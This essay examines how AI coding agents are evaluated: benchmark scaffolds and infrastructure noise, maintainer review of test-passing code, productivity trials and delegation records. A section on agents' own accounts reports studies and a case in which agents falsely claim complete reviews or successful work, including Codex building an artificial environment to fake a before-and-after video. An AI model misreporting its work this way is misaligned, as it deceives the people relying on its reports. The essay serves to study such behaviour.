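Costs differed more than success rates. The Shandong researchers found that cost per task differed by up to a factor of three with the same model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found that tokens per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40, while success rates differed by at most eight points.

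Scores also depend on the computer, because an agent installs software and runs tests while it works. If a step briefly needs more memory than the evaluators allow, the system may stop the agent even though its code was fine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine settings alone can change scores by more than the gaps between leading models. ZenML's summary of that work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the least and most restrictive of six settings.

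Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mostly prevented needless crashes. Above that level, extra resources let agents solve tasks they previously could not, so a test with very ample resources partly measures a different ability. For version 4.0, the team behind Terminal-Bench first ran the tasks with ample resources and then looked for limits that would not affect the scores. Another summary of Anthropic's findings, *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, advises readers to be sceptical of differences below three points unless the machines are documented.

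### Developers' scores and outside runs

A developer usually tests its model in a scaffold that suits it. An outside organisation can instead put every model in the same one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, did this with SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit found many of its tasks faulty. It used Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the developers' own figures and, for OpenAI's models, with a run in the company's Codex scaffold:

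| Model | Terminus-2, run by CAIS | Codex, run by CAIS | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not reported | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not reported | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points according to the developers, but trails it by 6.2 points when both use Terminus-2. Switching GPT-5.4 to Codex closes 4.2 points of the 7.2-point gap between its Terminus-2 score and OpenAI's figure. Chance, machine settings or the steps CAIS took to stop agents from looking up existing fixes could explain the rest.

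The uniform run is not necessarily fairer, because OpenAI's models may work best with the tools in Codex. A customer who plans to use Codex will care more about the middle column, while someone who wants to compare the models in her own scaffold may learn more from the first. Both need to know which scaffold produced the score.

Outside evaluators also change their methods. Epoch AI runs models on SWE-bench Verified in its own simple scaffold and publishes its tools, token limits and a list of changes. When it upgraded the scaffold, test environment and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It retested the main models and stopped showing the older results by default, because a chart that mixed the two would have shown progress that came partly from the new setup. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, which could change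 a score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

Launch announcements often give much less detail. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models and reported scores on DeepSWE. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) objected that these figures looked like a ranking but came from different setups that the companies had only partly disclosed.

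The companies also copied scores from elsewhere into their comparison tables. Google and Meta said so in their notes on methods. Marie inferred that OpenAI had done the same, because its table contained the same sequences of numbers as Anthropic's. He does not object to reusing published scores, but points out that a company may tune the setup for its own new model and then compare the result with older or less favourable scores for its rivals' models.

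On another benchmark, AutomationBench, Anthropic's table listed Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%, while Meta's listed them at 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both tables, so the large gap between the tables' scores probably comes from the setup or the version of the benchmark. But a reader who took the Opus 5 score from Anthropic and the GPT-5.6 Sol score from Meta would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead.

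### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures ability and includes a success rate in its definition. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

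A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so it cannot work dependably for 27 hours. The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success but only 63 minutes for 80%, about a fourteenth as long. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon for 90% would be about 14 minutes.

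If the ratio were the same for the best models in November, their 80% horizon would be about two hours. This is only an illustration, because METR had changed the tasks and the ratio varies between models. The 80% horizon could still double as quickly as the 50% horizon, in which case it would reach any given length about 14 months later.

The estimates for long tasks are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because few of the tasks were still hard enough to challenge the model. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

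The times are also for a person who is new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares this person to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

### What a report should disclose

The developer who filmed her to-do app could have kept viewers from mistaking her best result for a typical one with a longer caption: "Best of ten apps from the same prompt, the third wording I tried. Two of the ten passed all four checks. None of ten earlier apps, made at a higher temperature, worked." She could also have included the model, the scaffold and the cost. The success rate would still be very uncertain, because two successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%.

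Researchers can also give the success rate for each example they choose and print random examples, as Chen and colleagues did for Codex. Their appendix shows eight randomly chosen problems, with eight random samples for each, and marks every sample as correct or wrong. Eleven of the 64 samples (17%) are correct, and three problems have no correct sample. The model's average is 28.8%, but a gap this large can easily happen by chance with eight problems. The appendix still gives a much better idea of what the model usually wrote than the three correct programs in the main text.

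A benchmark report needs the same information on a larger scale. It should give the result of every attempt at every task, including crashes, and list any tasks the evaluators left out. It should also give the number of runs, the rule for choosing which one to publish, the scaffold and machine settings, the limits on effort, the cost and a margin of error.

Ganhotra would go further and require information about the benchmark itself. He proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements the tests impose, and what the organisers did to prevent leaks. If part of the benchmark is more trustworthy than the rest, the trail would also include a separate score for that part.

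He would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe what the test contained. The comparison may be sound, but nobody outside the company can check it.

Full disclosure could ruin the tests, because a list of unstated requirements gives away part of the answers, and published attempts may contain complete solutions that later models learn from. However, Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) note in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise.

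The objection applies to only part of what a report should contain, since the number of runs, the settings, the cost and the margin of error don't reveal the answers. For the rest, organisers can publish a sample of the tasks, as ExpertCrowd-SWE did, and let independent auditors examine the others. They can also release all the attempts once they retire a benchmark. Readers would then have to wait for some of the evidence and trust the auditors in the meantime.

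### Selected failures

Critics can mislead people in the same way by showing only failures. A system that succeeds nine times out of ten has a 90% chance of failing at least once in 22 attempts, so a single embarrassing output is weak evidence of how often it fails.

In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both critics of language models, tested GPT-3 on everyday reasoning for a sceptical magazine article. In one test, someone poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published alongside the article, reports all 157 of their tests. They judged 71 of the answers successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed, so readers could see that GPT-3 had succeeded nearly half the time.

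They also warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless" as a success rate. They had designed the questions to be difficult and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3. They dropped the questions the game answered well and kept no record of them, so nobody can work out how GPT-3 would have done on the full set.

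## Expert review of code that passes its tests

Marcus and Davis graded GPT-3's answers by hand because no program could decide whether a story made sense. Code is similarly hard to grade, because a program can pass its tests and still have flaws that justify rejecting it.

Suppose the developer's to-do app has grown into a project with several programmers, and one of them asks an agent to add due dates. The agent's code passes every test. A user can set a date, and the date is still there after the page reloads. A colleague who tries the app and reads the code may still object:

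- Overdue tasks look like all the others. The request did not mention them, but most users would expect some kind of warning.
- The project already had code for handling dates, and the agent wrote its own. Anyone who fixes a mistake in one version will have to remember the other.
- One function runs to 200 lines and uses names such as `data2`, so the next programmer will struggle to understand it.
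- The agent also changed the order in which the app lists tasks. Nobody asked for this, and no test covers it.

In an open-source project, the maintainers weigh such problems when they decide whether to merge a change into the project.

### Maintainers' verdicts on agents' code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small first attempt to measure the difference between passing tests and being ready to merge. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the human authors' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, at most one per task, and found none ready to merge.

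One task asks for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji into the several codes that make it up. Its 26 tests check the function's output on inputs ranging from an empty text to a family emoji. They do not check whether the agent documented the function or wrote tests of its own, although both matter in a project with hundreds of contributors. Such omissions were common in all the changes that METR's staff read:

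| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, the changes that passed had these problems about as often as those that failed. But four passing changes are a very small sample. An agent whose passing changes were acceptable half the time would produce four unacceptable ones in a row about once in 16 tries.

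The changes also had some value. METR's staff estimated that a person could make the four that passed mergeable in an average of 26 minutes, while the original authors had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. These are rough estimates by people who had not written the original code.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

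The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' results by it. For example, if the maintainers accepted changes for 34% of a model's tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

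The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 fixes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. If the true figure were 54%, the gap would shrink to about 15 points, so the main finding would still hold.

Some rejected changes passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. Others fixed it but broke something else, or worked but were badly written. Claude Opus 4 did much better on the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly more of its work. The reasons for rejection still showed some progress. On many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one failed only on quality, and untidy code that works is usually easier to repair than code that doesn't.

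The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after review. METR does not claim that the models could not have met the maintainers' standards with better instructions or feedback. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so these results do not justify halving the scores of current models.

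### A rubric written by maintainers

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a reusable benchmark for new models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and a rubric of weighted criteria for each one. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets. The agent's due-date feature might lose 10% for its badly named variables, but it would score zero if the maintainer had made "do not change the order of tasks" a blocker.

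The rubrics use several kinds of check besides ordinary tests. One runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail to show that they detect the problem. Another limits which files the agent may change. A language model can also adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, which avoids rejecting a solution over a function's name, as happened with the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified. A language model also judges matters such as readability against the maintainer's written criteria.

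In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first lines would go there. This counts as a blocker under the rubric, so the solution scores zero. A maintainer reviewing a colleague's work might instead ask for a quick correction, so solutions that score zero can range from useless code to code that needs a minute's work.

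The choice of tasks affected the scores as much as the rubrics did. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues published all three figures, but a headline with only the 13.4% figure would have made the model look far worse.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. It puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the existing code. If a request reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, for example, the agent should fix both. All the models scored lower than on version 1.1:

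| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

A solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for lesser faults, so the share of solutions that cleared every blocker is at least as high as the score. The scores therefore don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would accept. Each score also comes from the level of reasoning effort that worked best for that model, which slightly favours every model.

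Cognition has a commercial interest in how customers judge coding agents, and it keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot check whether the blockers are reasonable. The benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) also grades more than whether the code works. More than half of its pass-or-fail criteria cover other things, such as warning the user about a risk. Its results for the leading agents are similar, with the strongest passing about half their attempts.

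### Most of the tests, few of the assignments

A maintainer who writes a rubric knows all the requirements, but in a company different people often know different parts of them. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark that places an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each with limited knowledge. The agent has to find out what to build, resolve contradictions and write the code, which private tests then grade. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real project. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent starts with a note of just over 200 words, and the requirements are spread over an average of six colleagues.

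The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for the new behaviour but fully completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments respectively, less than 8% each.

Both numbers can be true because an assignment counts as complete only if nothing is missing. Suppose a garage wants its invoicing tool to give a discount to companies with many vehicles. Six colleagues each know one requirement, and each requirement has one test:

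| Requirement | Agent's result |
|---|---|
| The invoice shows the discount | Pass |
| The tool subtracts the discount before adding tax | Pass |
| Tyres are excluded | Fail |
| Old invoices keep their totals | Pass |
| The monthly report lists discounts separately | Fail |
| The owner can switch the discount off | Pass |

The agent passes 67% of the tests, but the garage loses money every time it sells tyres to one of these customers. If an agent had an independent 63% chance of meeting each of the six requirements, it would meet all six about 6% of the time (0.63⁶). That is close to the actual result, but partly by luck, because real assignments vary in size and one mistake can break several tests.

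This simple model doesn't match the results when the agents received all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra and a model called Seed Evolving then passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, which brought GPT-6 Astra to roughly 79%. The share of completed assignments should have risen sharply, to about 24% for GPT-6 Astra (0.79⁶), but it did not change. Most assignments may contain at least one requirement that the agents rarely get right even when they know about it. An agent that always met five of the garage's requirements and always failed the sixth would pass 83% of the tests without ever completing the assignment.

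Communication was still a problem. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often failed to ask again. Agents could do better in a real company, where colleagues might volunteer what they know or notice a mistake halfway through. They could also do worse, because private tests don't check for design faults that would lead a maintainer to reject the code.

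The 63% is encouraging for a manager who plans to finish the work herself. But she has to know which requirements are missing, and 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests.

### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, including some outside programming. Evaluators judge the agent's work more as a customer would, by whether it is at least as good as the professional's. Devin's launch video also featured a paid freelance job, but the index uses a fixed set of projects and counts the failures.

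When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The 2.5% score was a fair measure of what agents could deliver in 2025, but a poor guide to how much they would have to improve to deliver much more. If a client accepts a ten-part project only when all ten parts are good, an agent that gets each part right 69% of the time, independently of the others, succeeds on 2.5% of projects. Raising the success rate on each part by a third, to 92%, raises the share of acceptable projects more than sixteenfold, to over 40%. An all-or-nothing score can therefore stay near zero while the underlying work improves, and then climb quickly.

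Part of the rise could come from better scaffolds or higher effort limits, and the 41.3% figure was reported by the developer. But the other two models also scored about eight times as high as the best agent of 2025. Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half the projects, and a client choosing among the three models would have seen very different success rates.

SWE-CoWork's 8% may become outdated just as fast. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) reports results from another all-or-nothing test, in which agents do general office work on 56 simulated workdays. A day counts only if the agent fulfils every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6% of the days, although 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20%. The tasks differ too much to compare the two benchmarks directly, but a strict scoring rule evidently no longer guarantees a low score for the best model.

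### The agent's own account of its work

Most people read an agent's closing message rather than the full record of its actions. The message describes only selected parts of hours of work, much as a launch video shows only selected parts of a product. Researchers can check the record for what the message leaves out.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using a set of tests called OverclaimBench. They had twelve agents review collections of files, for example to find security faults in a billing service. All the files fit within each model's context window. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

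Despite this lenient rule, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. What they told the user about these incomplete reviews varied:

| Final report on an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that the review was complete | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

The misleading reviews, shown in the first two rows, made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew to check further.

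Smyth and colleagues designed the five scenarios to demand thoroughness, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their rates therefore do not estimate the share of all agent reports that mislead. Serious cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The two studies also measure different things, since Zhang counted only severe cases and included sessions in which the agent may have had nothing to hide.

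An overstated report can be hard to spot because most of it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to replace a text box with a drop-down menu. The agent updated one form, checked that the software still built, and reported, "All changes are in place". The separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text boxes.

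In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a misleading demonstration by OpenAI's Codex. He had asked it to find the change that introduced a bug in a user interface. After several impossible answers, it named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video and received one that convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it.

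Something seemed wrong, so Luu ran both versions of the real software by hand and found that the change had not caused the bug. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the failure. The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu thought the agent had still saved him a great deal of time. But his case shows that even a before-and-after video is weak evidence if the agent controls what the video shows.

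### Limits of human judging

Expert review catches faults that tests and agents' reports miss, but it is expensive, while tests cost little to rerun. At 40 hours per task, the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person. Cognition can reuse its rubrics on new models, but METR, whose maintainers judged each change individually, would have to pay for new reviews every time.

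The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes, which suggests that experts also disagree. They rated those fixes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so most of the doubt concerned the final details. Even when METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the agents' scores were only about half of their test scores, so the finding does not depend on a few overly strict decisions. But each change apparently had only one reviewer, so the study cannot show whether the human fixes were rejected because maintainers disagree or because standards had risen since the projects merged them.

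The small number of reviewers also limits the results. The gap between the tests and the maintainers' decisions was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could be due to the project or to that person's taste. Having a second pytest maintainer review the changes might settle this, but having the same person review more changes would not.

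Reviewers who know that a machine wrote the code may judge it more harshly, or trust it too readily because it looks polished. In METR's 2025 study, the staff knew that a machine had written the code. In 2026 METR withheld the authorship, but a maintainer could still recognise an old fix from her own project or the style of a language model. METR could estimate the effect of suspected authorship by asking reviewers to guess who wrote each change and comparing their guesses with their decisions. Hiding the author also removes information that reviewers normally have. A maintainer may read a trusted colleague's change quickly but run an agent's code herself, as Luu did.

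## Trials and records of everyday use

Expert review can show whether a change is good enough to merge, but not whether the agent saved anyone time. A programmer who spends an hour instructing an agent and another hour correcting its work may get an excellent change that she could have written herself in 90 minutes. To measure the time saved, researchers have to study people doing their own jobs.

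In everyday use, tasks come from the work itself, such as fixing a bug that a customer reported or making a garage's invoices show a new tax rate. Nobody picked these tasks because they would look good in a video or separate two models on a leaderboard. Researchers study such work by running randomized trials or by analysing records of what people have already done with AI. In a randomized trial, they decide by chance when people may use AI, so a difference in results is evidence of the AI's effect, at least for those people and tools. Records can cover many thousands of tasks, but people chose which tasks to give the AI, so the tasks are not a random sample of anyone's work.

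### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

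Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported the time they spent and submitted the finished work to their projects for the usual review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

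Using a coin flip to decide which tasks allow AI matters because developers normally make that choice themselves. If a developer used AI for simple fixes and wrote the difficult features by hand, the tasks she did with AI would take less time than the others even if the AI didn't help.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates, and the 19% figure corrects for this. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

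| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' predictions | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' predictions | 38% less |
| Developers before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The recordings show that when developers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

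Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of the AI, and it was often unreliable. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The developers also knew the code so well that they needed little help, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. These explanations are tentative because each relies on comparisons within a small dataset.

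The trial is good evidence that these tools slowed these developers down. It is much weaker evidence about beginners, new projects or unfamiliar code, and the researchers warn against applying it to such cases. The result is also dated, because METR's estimate of the best models' time horizon has since grown more than twentyfold.

### Why the developers misjudged the effect

The developers' belief that AI had saved them time is at least as informative as the slowdown. For a task that would have taken an hour without AI, they thought AI had cut the time to 48 minutes, but the measured effect would have lengthened it to about 71. They were reasonably good at judging time in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is a perfect match.

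A developer does each task only once, so she can't compare how long it takes with and without the tool. She has to judge the tool from memory. A function that appears in ten seconds is memorable, while the 20 minutes she then spends correcting it feel like ordinary work. Her impression may therefore be selective in much the same way as a showcase output, even though she doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

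The trial did not test this explanation. Alternatively, AI may make work less tiring, as some of the developers reported, and easier work may seem to take less time. In either case, an experienced user's sincere claim that a tool has made her 20% faster is weak evidence that it has.

### An earlier trial with the opposite result

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Programmers with GitHub Copilot took 56% less time than those without it.

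Better technology cannot explain the difference between this result and METR's. Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex model at the time, which was much weaker than the Claude models available in METR's trial. With the same tasks and people, the later trial should have shown the larger benefit.

The tasks are a more likely explanation. The web server was small and self-contained, so nobody needed to understand an existing project. The programmers could see the tests their program had to pass, and the model's training data probably included many similar servers. METR's developers worked on code they understood far better than the AI did, and their changes had to satisfy a reviewer as well as the tests. Their experience may also have mattered, since most earlier studies found that AI helps less experienced workers more.

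Becker and colleagues cite another trial with set tasks that found a 21% speed-up, and several studies of real work that found output increases of 14% to 51%. The studies of real work measured output by counting lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject). AI can raise these counts without helping developers get more done. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but the tools slowed their work down. A study that only counted lines would have reported a large productivity gain.

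### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes that AI helped.

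The researchers think AI probably did speed developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

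Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her five hours by hand. AI makes no difference on eight of them and cuts the other two to half an hour each. This reduces her total from 50 hours to 41, or by 18%. If she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no benefit.

METR (2026) also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Agents made the time spent on a task harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

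Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would stop them from holding back particular tasks. But even more developers might then refuse to join, since half would have to give up AI completely.

Another solution is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone used AI, the pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also used a single task chosen by the researchers, so it lacked the main advantage of studying everyday work.

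A cheaper method is to estimate time savings from records. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff, using a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. These estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people actually spent. The researcher who did the analysis believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. The sessions include only work that people chose to do with Claude Code, and some of it may not have been worth doing by hand.

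### OpenAI's record of delegated research

OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. The company released the latest figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates for tasks that agents finished without human help:

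| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

This is valuable evidence because the tasks came from real research and nobody chose them to make a benchmark look good. But the researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices affect the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If one task in five is monitoring, its overall rate is 36%. If researchers learn what it does well and make monitoring four tasks in five, the same agent's rate rises to 68%.

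Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because an agent can be much better suited to one three-hour human task than to another. OpenAI itself warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

Changes in delegation can also hide progress. People who come to trust an agent may give it harder work, which lowers its success rate. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The doubling of OpenAI's rate could therefore overstate or understate how much its agents improved. OpenAI could measure the improvement by running its March and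 October agents on the same random sample of requests, with the project files restored to their state before the work began.

The results also depend on who does the estimating. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If, for example, 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 47 fail and 13 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones raises the success rate from 40% to 46%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so combining figures from the two reports would not give a reliable longer trend.

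Success rates also depend on what counts as success. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut the rate by more than half. Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task under human supervision. That share was 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

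OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about the value of agents. The median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months. This shows how highly they value agents, but METR's first trial is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of time saved.

### Pull requests from agents

Public projects provide a much larger record that outsiders can examine. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) analyses more than 33,000 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to popular GitHub projects (those with more than 100 stars). Maintainers merged documentation and changes to build and testing systems most often, and performance improvements and bug fixes least often.

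*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives acceptance rates for several kinds of task:

| Kind of change | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

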